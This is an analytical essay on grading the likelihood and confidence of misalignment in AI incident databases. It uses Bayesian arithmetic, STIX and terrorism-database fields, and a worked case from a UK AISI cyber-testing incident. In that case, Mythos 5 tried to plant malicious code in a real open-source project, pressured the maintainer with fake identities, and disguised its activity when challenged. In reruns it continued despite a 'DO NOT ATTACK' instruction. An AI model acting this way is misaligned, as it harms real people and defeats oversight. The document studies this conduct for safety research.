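0.133 × 4 = 0.533, or 35 per cent

0.533 × 8 = 4.27, or 81 per cent

| Latest evidence | Likelihood | Term in Directive 203 | IPCC term | Highest permitted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News story | 12% | very unlikely | unlikely | Low |
| Log | 35% | unlikely | about as likely as not | Moderate |
| Reruns | 81% | very likely | likely | High |

The two scales give different words at every step. If one editor used the IPCC's terms after the news story and another used the American terms after the log, both would write "unlikely", although the estimate had almost tripled. Under the IPCC's rules, only the last row would normally get a likelihood, because the other two lack high confidence.

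Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that people react worse to a 10 per cent chance of dying than to a 90 per cent chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures. After the news story, the record could state a 12 per cent chance that misalignment was a cause and an 88 per cent chance that it was not.

If the log had instead shown the agent describing the database as a practice copy, the ratio might have been 1/5 rather than 4, and the likelihood would have fallen from 12 to about 3 per cent. The permitted confidence would still have risen from low to moderate, because the editor would have known much more about the case.

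To get a ratio like 4, an editor has to average the probability of the evidence across the rival explanations. Suppose the probability of a log containing both facts is 80 per cent under misalignment, 30 per cent under a capability failure and 10 per cent under a faulty environment. If the two rivals are equally probable and the editor has ruled out misuse, their average is 20 per cent, and the ratio is 80/20, or 4. If a capability failure were the only serious rival, the ratio would be 80/30, or about 2.7. An editor who compares misalignment only with the rival that fits the evidence worst will exaggerate the case for misalignment.

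The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. The three ratios multiply to 38.4, so an editor who started at 2 per cent would end at 44 per cent, and one who started at 30 would end at 94. Courts have the same problem, because jurors can reasonably start from different figures. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, explain that forensic experts are therefore often told to state only the likelihood ratio and leave the starting odds to whoever decides the case. A database could print the combined ratio beside the likelihood, so that readers who disagree with starting at 10 per cent can substitute their own figure.

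### Evidence that shares a source

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one allows for the evidence already counted. For a second piece of evidence E₂ that arrives after E₁, the ratio is

P(E₂ | misalignment, E₁) / P(E₂ | rivals only, E₁)

Suppose that after the log comes out, the developer publishes a blog post quoting it, and the agent writes a confession based on the same text. Either might deserve a ratio of 4 if it were the only evidence. After the log, both ratios are close to 1, because anybody who had read it could have predicted the quotations, and the agent could have produced the confession whatever the cause. The likelihood should therefore stay at about 35 per cent. Multiplying the odds by 4 twice more would wrongly raise it to 90 per cent.

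Significance's *Statistics in court* describes a case of this mistake, a nineteenth-century dispute over whether a signature on Sylvia Howland's will was forged. An expert named Peirce compared it with a known signature, found that all 30 downstrokes matched, and multiplied the probabilities of each match. He got one in 2,666 million million million, or roughly one in five per stroke. In 1980 Paul Meier and Sandy Zabell objected that the matches were probably not independent. Someone with a steady hand who matches on ten strokes will probably match on the eleventh.

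The editor can avoid the error by treating related items as a single piece of evidence and estimating how probable the log, the blog post and the confession are together under each cause. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensics, recommends this for correlated evidence. For complicated trials, statisticians can use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which items depend on which, with probabilities attached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses them. Incident editors will rarely have the probabilities for one, but even a sketch of the arrows would show that the blog post and the confession both depend on the log.

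Much evidence is neither a copy nor fully independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, then k estimates are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three are worth 1.5 and fifteen are worth less than two. Their own simulation uses yes-or-no reports that are each right 65 per cent of the time. Three independent reports that agree multiply the odds by 6.4. If they come from one source and the correlation is 0.3, they multiply the odds by only 2.9, though a single report would give 1.9.

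Counting such a source once therefore discards some evidence. Shao and colleagues also found that telling language models to count each source once can make them less accurate. The instruction moved the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol further from the correct probability when the reports were independent, though it helped Claude Haiku 5.5 when they were exact copies. For an editor who can't tell how closely two news stories are related, counting them as one is still the safer mistake. Anyone who uses a model to combine a database's reports should test the instruction on that model first.

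### Objections to fixed limits

A critic could object that the tier of a piece of evidence is a poor guide to how well it distinguishes between possible causes. If an agent wrote no reasoning before it acted, its complete log may fit misalignment and a capability failure equally well. But a newspaper interview in which an engineer admits typing the order to delete would nearly settle the cause, even though it's only a press account.

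This is true, but the likelihood ratio already accounts for how well the evidence separates causes, and the tiers do not limit that ratio. Confidence covers the risk that the ratio is badly wrong, perhaps because lines are missing from the log or the engineer is protecting a colleague. Editors could judge that risk case by case, but readers would have no way to check an editor's impression of a source. Tiers depend on something readers can check, such as whether a record rests on a screenshot or a full log.

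Fixed limits will still discard some strong evidence from low tiers. *Methods for the Development of Healthcare Practice Recommendations* acknowledges a similar problem with GRADE, since the quality of evidence is a continuum and any division into levels is somewhat arbitrary. It argues that simplicity and transparency matter more. That is a good argument for a database with many editors, because records graded by different standards can't be compared. It is less convincing for a single important incident, where an arbitrary limit could hide the best evidence available.

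The rule should therefore allow documented exceptions. An editor could go one level above the limit if the record named the evidence and explained why that evidence would be very unlikely under each rival cause, and if a second editor agreed. In medicine, for example, studies without a comparison group normally provide very weak evidence about a treatment's effects. But Guyatt and colleagues accept one such study, of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, as high-certainty evidence that the procedure perforates the bowel in 0.85 of every 1,000 cases. People who have not had a colonoscopy almost never suffer a perforation in a given month, so hardly anything else could explain the perforations.

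An incident database might receive share links from forty unconnected users, all showing the same model acknowledge a restriction and then evade it in the same way. One link would justify only low confidence, since a saved instruction could explain the behavior. Forty users are unlikely to have saved the same instruction, so raising the grade to moderate would be a reasonable exception. *A defense of Columbo* describes ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, as more incriminating than one piece with a ratio of 10 billion, even though the two are mathematically equal. That makes sense if any single piece might be mistaken.

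The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer would not qualify, because careless or malicious prompting remains a reasonable explanation.

Exceptions could become routine. NIU found that American analysts seemed to have drifted towards "moderate" as a default, and incident editors may do the same under a rule that allows moderate confidence for two common kinds of evidence. A database could publish the share of its grades that rely on an exception, so readers would notice if that share kept growing.

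### When the developer withholds the log

This rule lets a developer keep confidence in a claim of misalignment low by releasing nothing, which is probably the proposal's most serious practical weakness. A company that publishes its logs risks having an incident recorded as misalignment with "moderate confidence", while a more secretive competitor gets "low".

The same limits apply to every cause, though, so companies gain less from secrecy. A company that blames a faulty environment without showing data is offering a convenient explanation, so its account also gets low confidence. A database would record the innocent explanation with high confidence only if the company let outsiders see the logs and rerun the task. Withholding data also doesn't lower the likelihood.

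Whether withholding should raise the likelihood depends on how often developers do it when they have nothing to hide. Drug companies provide a rare measurement. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 38 trials that the FDA judged positive, 37 were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were not. The likelihood ratio for an unpublished trial was therefore

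(22/36) / (1/38) ≈ 23

When a trial went unpublished, that was strong evidence of a disappointing result. Researchers could work this out only because the FDA had a list of all the trials.

No list of AI incidents shows how often developers withhold logs in misalignment cases and in others, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep logs private, such as customers' data and legal advice. If developers withheld logs in 80 per cent of misalignment cases and 60 per cent of others, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.33, and a withheld log would raise a 12 per cent likelihood of misalignment to only 15 per cent. Because the real figures are unknown, an editor should leave the likelihood unchanged and record that the developer has the log but has not released it. If regulators collected logs with incident reports, somebody could eventually measure the ratio, and this advice might have to change.

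### Undercounting, overcounting and "not assessable"

Any rule that turns doubt into a yes or a no will distort the count of misalignment incidents. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that wording a finding to avoid false alarms makes it easier to miss real effects, and vice versa. The classifier in *Scheming in the wild* labels unclear cases as ordinary error, so it will miss some misalignment. A database that recorded every suspected case as misalignment would count some ordinary errors too.

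Suppose a database has ten records with a misalignment likelihood of 12 per cent, ten with 35 and ten with 81. If the likelihoods are accurate on average, the expected number of misalignment cases is

10 × 0.12 + 10 × 0.35 + 10 × 0.81 = 12.8

An editor who classified every incident as error unless misalignment was almost certain would report no cases of misalignment. A threshold of 66 per cent gives ten cases, and one of 33 per cent gives twenty. Adding up the likelihoods requires no threshold, though readers can still apply one. The total is only as accurate as the likelihoods, so the database should also report how much of it comes from low-confidence records.

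Editors should enter a likelihood even when they are unsure. ODNI similarly tells American intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Weak reports can also be useful in large numbers. *Scheming in the wild* compares its collection with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Nobody can vouch for every report, but regulators can look for patterns and investigate them.

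An editor can't honestly assign a likelihood when the sources contain no evidence about the system's goal or what it understood, as in the Kiro outage. The editor should record such an incident as "not assessable" and state whether the developer is withholding the evidence, the evidence no longer exists, or nobody has looked for it. Editors should use "unlikely" only when they have evidence about the cause and it points mostly to explanations other than misalignment.

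A researcher who treats "not assessable" as "unlikely" will conclude that misalignment is rare wherever developers publish little. If a database's editors instead enter the starting figure, say 10 per cent, for each of 200 such records, the total rises by 20 misalignment cases for which nobody has any evidence. These records should stay out of the total, with their number printed beside it.

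## The fields of a graded record, filled in for one incident

An editor who follows these limits needs fields for a likelihood, a confidence level and the reason a cause is "not assessable". People who track computer attacks and terrorism have used similar fields for years, and an AI incident database could borrow from both.

### A confidence value for threat intelligence

Security teams share information about computer attacks in a standard format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) lets whoever creates an entry give it a confidence value from 0 to 100 for how sure they are that the data are correct. If they give no value, the confidence is unspecified rather than zero. They can also give a value to the link between two entries, such as the claim that a certain group was behind a series of attacks. This lets an analyst record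 high confidence that the attacks happened but low confidence about who carried them out.

The number becomes ambiguous when software converts it into words. OASIS, which publishes the standard, has mandatory conversion tables for several scales, and these use the same number for confidence, credibility and likelihood.

| STIX value | Confidence | Admiralty credibility | Directive 203 term, as OASIS converts it |
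|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Low | 5: improbable | very unlikely |
| 50 | Medium | 3: possibly true | roughly even chance |
| 70 | High | 2: probably true | likely |
| 85 | High | 1: confirmed by other sources | very likely |

An analyst who enters "low" confidence gets a value of 15, which another program may display as "very unlikely". In an incident database, weak evidence of misalignment would then appear as a finding that misalignment was very unlikely. A participant who signed as John raised a similar concern on the designers' mailing list in 2016. He warned that if software converted "high" to the top of the Admiralty code, readers would think other sources had confirmed the information, even if none had. The published tables still allow that conversion.

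The tables also depart from Directive 203 by putting "likely" at 60 to 79 per cent instead of 55 to 80. More detail can be lost when a record moves between programs. According to EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, the documentation for a commercial product, the software files every value from 1 to 29 as "low" and exports it as 15. A value of 29, which is "unlikely" in the OASIS table, therefore becomes "very unlikely" although nobody has reconsidered it. An incident database can avoid these errors by keeping likelihood and confidence in separate fields and exporting exactly what the editor entered.

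Readers also can't tell from a number alone how a score was reached. The US cybersecurity agency CISA therefore explains in its *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* that its scores depend on whether the data are confirmed, logical and consistent. Incident editors can likewise write down their reasons for a confidence level.

In STIX, the creator of an entry can correct it by issuing a new version, but OASIS recommends a new entry if the meaning changes materially, giving a change in the attacker's country as an example. By the same rule, an editor who raises the figure for misalignment from 35 to 60 per cent would issue a new version, while one who rewrites the claim would create a new entry.

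### A field for doubt about terrorism

The Global Terrorism Database has a problem closer to that of attributing an incident to misalignment, because whether an attack counts as terrorism depends partly on its motive. START, the University of Maryland research consortium that runs the database, includes events that were very possibly, but not certainly, terrorism. Under its *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), researchers mark these events "yes" in a field called "Doubt Terrorism Proper" and choose the most likely alternative from five: insurgency, another type of crime, conflict between or within groups, lack of intent, and action by a state. Users can filter out the doubtful cases.

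The alternative explanation is the most useful part of this design because it shows readers what else may have happened. But researchers can name only one alternative and can record doubt only as yes or no. An event with a 20 per cent chance of being terrorism would probably never enter the database.

START also codes missing information inconsistently. In the doubt field, −9 means that nobody collected the information when the case was first coded, so users can't mistake missing data for certainty. In the fields for the inclusion criteria, 0 can mean either that an event failed a criterion or that the sources gave no indication. An AI incident database should follow the doubt field's practice and distinguish "not assessable" from an empty field.

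*Who Said We Were Terrorists?*, a critique of these labels and filters, concludes that the definition of terrorism affects what researchers later infer about groups and government policy. It also argues that researchers often lack a proper framework for assessing error in such data. Counts of misalignment incidents will have both problems.

### Eleven fields

| Field | What the editor enters |
|---|---|
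| Proposition | One sentence that evidence could count against |
| Rival causes | Every serious alternative, with a note if several could be true together |
| Likelihood | The term, the scale and the range, such as "likely (Directive 203, 55–80%)" |
| Confidence | Low, moderate or high, with reasons |
| Evidence | Each item's tier, its origin, and what its source stood to gain |
| Missing evidence | What is missing, and whether someone is withholding it, it no longer exists or nobody has looked |
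| What would change the grade | A possible finding, and the direction in which it would move the grade |
| Assessor | Who graded the claim, and any ties to the parties |
| Date | The day of the grade and of the latest evidence considered |
| Dissent | Any different grade from another editor or a party, with reasons |
| Earlier versions | Every previous grade, its date and the reason for the change |

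Each proposition gets its own set of fields, so one incident can have several sets. Before new evidence arrives, editors should fill in what would change the grade, since it is easy to look at a surprising log afterwards and decide they had expected it.

### The British incident as graded in August

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two simulated computer networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

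In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* describes these events using "reportedly" and "allegedly", links to AISI's technical report and gives no cause. An editor with the eleven fields could have used Directive 203's terms to grade four separate claims in August. The likelihoods below reflect one reasonable reading of AISI's account, and another editor might choose different ones.

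| Proposition | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in at least 10 of the 122 runs | almost certain (95–99%) | High |
| Misconfigured prompts contributed to some of these actions | likely (55–80%) | Low |
| In some runs, an agent used unsanctioned means although the intended route was open | very likely (80–95%) | Moderate |
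| Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer it attacked was a real person | unlikely to likely (20–80%) | Low |

The evidence for the actions themselves is excellent. AISI had the transcripts, its security team had noticed unusual traffic, and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that some of the activity broke its rules. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gave a matching figure of nine affected runs out of Mythos 5's 43. The proposition includes "at least" because AISI's search may have missed something. It counts runs rather than actions because most of the 19 actions belonged to one agent's sustained campaign.

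AISI reports that misconfigured prompts in some runs led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. This report is more credible because AISI had no model of its own to excuse and was admitting its own mistake. Confidence is still low because AISI does not compare how often agents misbehaved with faulty and correct prompts.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21 per cent of Mythos 5's runs (9 of 43), in 3 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's (1 of 35) and in none of the other five models' 44 runs. If all the models received a similar mix of prompts, the prompts were probably only part of the cause, and something about Mythos 5 also mattered. That may have been its capability rather than its goals, because a less capable model might be unable to run a campaign with several fake accounts.

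AISI states that agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions to solve the task as intended. The third likelihood is still short of "almost certain" because an agent can have the right instructions, try to follow them and fail. The word "unsanctioned" also needs care because, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised the technical report, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. AISI explains that the need for such instructions had not been clear with models that had received alignment training. The agents certainly used means that AISI did not intend, but this alone doesn't show that AISI or Anthropic had made it known that those means were unwanted.

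The fourth claim is the hardest to grade. AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and called its findings so far "a mixed picture". The technical report, in a passage Willison quotes, refers to "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", which leaves open what the agent believed they were. Press coverage could add little because AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American. The entry therefore spans three of the directive's terms. "Roughly even chance" alone would be too precise, because it covers only 45 to 55 per cent, and "not assessable" would be wrong, because AISI had evidence for and against the claim.

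### The revision in October

On 23 October, AISI (2026) announced the results of a longer investigation, and Anthropic published its own assessment the same day. The AISI team had access to the full chain of thought. In the original run, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas" and written that they were simulated. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this false belief explained the attack.

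During a long task, software periodically replaces an agent's transcript with a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

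After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

This evidence makes the fourth claim less likely. When Mythos 5 had only the information from the July run, it usually did not answer that the attack would harm a real person, so it probably did not judge the maintainer to be real in July either. But the false belief does not explain the attack, because Mythos 5 attacked just as often in situations where its answers contradicted that belief.

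An editor should therefore add a fifth proposition, that Mythos 5 would have attacked even if it had judged the maintainer to be real. A rating of "likely (55–80%)" with moderate confidence seems about right. The main reason for caution is that the reruns really were simulated, and Mythos 5 may have noticed this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real people.

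The result also shows why an editor needs to check both a system's actions and its answers when judging whether it understood something. Mythos 5's actions didn't change with the information, so by its actions alone, it would seem to have understood nothing. But its answers did change, which shows that it could use the information when someone asked.

The samples with an explicit ban are evidence on whether Mythos 5 used means it had been told were unwanted. It attacked in three of them, or 12 per cent, but the sample is small and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. Without the ban it attacked in every sample, which suggests that the lack of a clear ban in July contributed a great deal to the incident. Mythos 5 may have been confused in the three attacks, because with the ban added, the summary contained contradictory statements, and the model commented on them in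 at least one case.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour "motivated reasoning" as an explanation, meaning that the model reached the conclusion that let it continue. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

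We would expect bad judgement alone to produce some mistakes in the other direction, so this is evidence of motivated reasoning, but it isn't conclusive. A model that has spent much of its training in simulations might expect them everywhere, whether or not that suited its task. The models also gave invalid arguments when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real and no attack depended on the answer. Bad judgement therefore remains a serious alternative explanation, and an editor could reasonably grade misalignment as likely (55–80%), with moderate confidence.

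Press reports simplified the finding. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) could mean that the model recognised the harm and went ahead, or that it never considered the harm. In the reruns, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacks, depending on the model, so models often attacked without explicitly considering harm.

The full entry for the fourth proposition would now look like this.

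| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Mythos 5 knew that the maintainer it attacked was a real person |
| Rival causes | It misjudged the evidence; it accepted the belief that let it continue; it never considered the question. More than one may be true |
| Likelihood | Unlikely (Directive 203, 20–45%) |
| Confidence | Moderate: full chain of thought and reruns of the model, but only in simulation |
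| Evidence | Investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues, whose institute ran the test; disclosure by Anthropic, the developer, based on the same incident |
| Missing evidence | Unredacted transcripts, withheld from the public; METR's review, still to come |
| What would change the grade | Up: reasoning from July that identifies the maintainer as real before the attack. Down: a finding by METR that the model consistently took the maintainer for a simulation |
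| Assessor | An editor with no ties to AISI or Anthropic |
| Date | December 2026, on evidence published up to November |
| Dissent | None recorded on this claim |
| Earlier versions | August 2026: unlikely to likely (20–80%), low confidence, when AISI called its evidence mixed |

The reruns don't justify high confidence, because AISI was investigating an incident in its own test. It also shared and discussed findings with Anthropic throughout, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate teams. In August, AISI announced that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. By the time of the October findings, it was sharing transcripts and access with METR for that review.

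XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being tested. That dispute belongs under a separate proposition about the newer models, because neither answer would change what Mythos 5 knew in July.

### Counting graded records

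If a database has ten incidents, each with a 30 per cent likelihood of misalignment, the expected number of misalignment cases is three (10 × 0.3). The database still has no identified case, because each incident probably has another cause, so a journalist who asks for an example should not be given one. If the journalist asks how common misalignment is, the answer should be that about three of the ten incidents are expected to be cases, but nobody knows which.

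Suppose ten incidents each have a 30 per cent chance of having been caused by misalignment. If their causes are independent, the chance that misalignment caused none of them is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. But if all ten involve the same model and their grades depend on the same unanswered question about its training, there might be a 30 per cent chance that misalignment caused all ten and a 70 per cent chance that it caused none. The expected number is still three, even though exactly three is then impossible. A database should therefore mark records whose grades depend on a shared question.

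When editors enter ranges, the total should be a range too. Ten records graded "unlikely (20–45%)" give an expected number between 2 and 4.5.

A count also needs a unit, because the British case could add one incident, ten runs or 19 actions to a total. START treats attacks as separate incidents if there is a gap between them in time or place, but place means little for agents on the internet. The runs weren't fully separate either, since one agent posted public instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. It seems safest to count the whole case once, as the AI Incident Database does. For the same reason, the total should include only the grade for misalignment itself, not the grades for the supporting propositions.

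### Checking agreement and calibration

To measure agreement, a database's maintainers could give two editors the same sources and propositions and have them grade separately before any discussion. Each editor should also write propositions from scratch for some incidents, because editors who agree on every grade might still choose different claims to grade.

For likelihoods, the average gap in percentage points is easy to understand. For confidence levels, the raw rate of agreement can mislead. Suppose both editors grade 90 per cent of records "low" and the rest "moderate". They would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent, by chance. If they actually agree on 86 per cent, the unweighted version of the kappa statistic used in the transcript study is

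(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

That is poor agreement, despite the impressive 86 per cent. A database should publish both figures.

Calibration is harder to check because someone has to find out what really happened. The database needs to keep earlier versions of its records so that the original grades can be compared with the results of any later investigation. If investigators conclude only that a claim is 85 per cent likely to be true, it could count as 0.85 of a case.

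An editor could achieve good calibration by entering the average rate every time, so calibration alone isn't enough. The Brier score also reflects how well the editor tells true claims from false ones. It is the average squared difference between the likelihood and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better. Suppose three claims in ten are true. An editor who enters 30 per cent for all ten scores 0.21, while one who enters 80 per cent for the true ones and 10 per cent for the others scores about 0.02.

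Investigated incidents are not a random sample. AISI discovered its incident because an agent triggered a security alert by using Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. An agent that triggered no alert might have escaped notice. While preparing material for METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed. The Global Terrorism Database had a similar problem in 2012, when recorded attacks rose sharply, partly because data collection had become more efficient.

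This selection can make well-calibrated editors look wrong. Suppose they grade 100 incidents at 30 per cent and exactly 30 are misalignment. Investigators take up 60 per cent of the misalignment cases, because these look more alarming, and 20 per cent of the others. They examine 18 of the former and 14 of the latter, and find misalignment in

18 / (18 + 14) ≈ 56 per cent

The editors appear to have badly underestimated misalignment, even though their grades were perfect. The error could also be in the opposite direction if developers released logs mainly when the logs cleared their models. If the editors knew the two investigation rates, they could recover the original 30 and 70 by dividing 18 by 0.6 and 14 by 0.2, but in practice nobody knows these rates.

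A better check would be to choose some records at random and ask developers or regulators to open the logs for those incidents. At first this would catch only large errors, because among 20 incidents graded as 30 per cent likely to involve misalignment, finding anywhere from 2 to 10 cases of it would be consistent with that grade.
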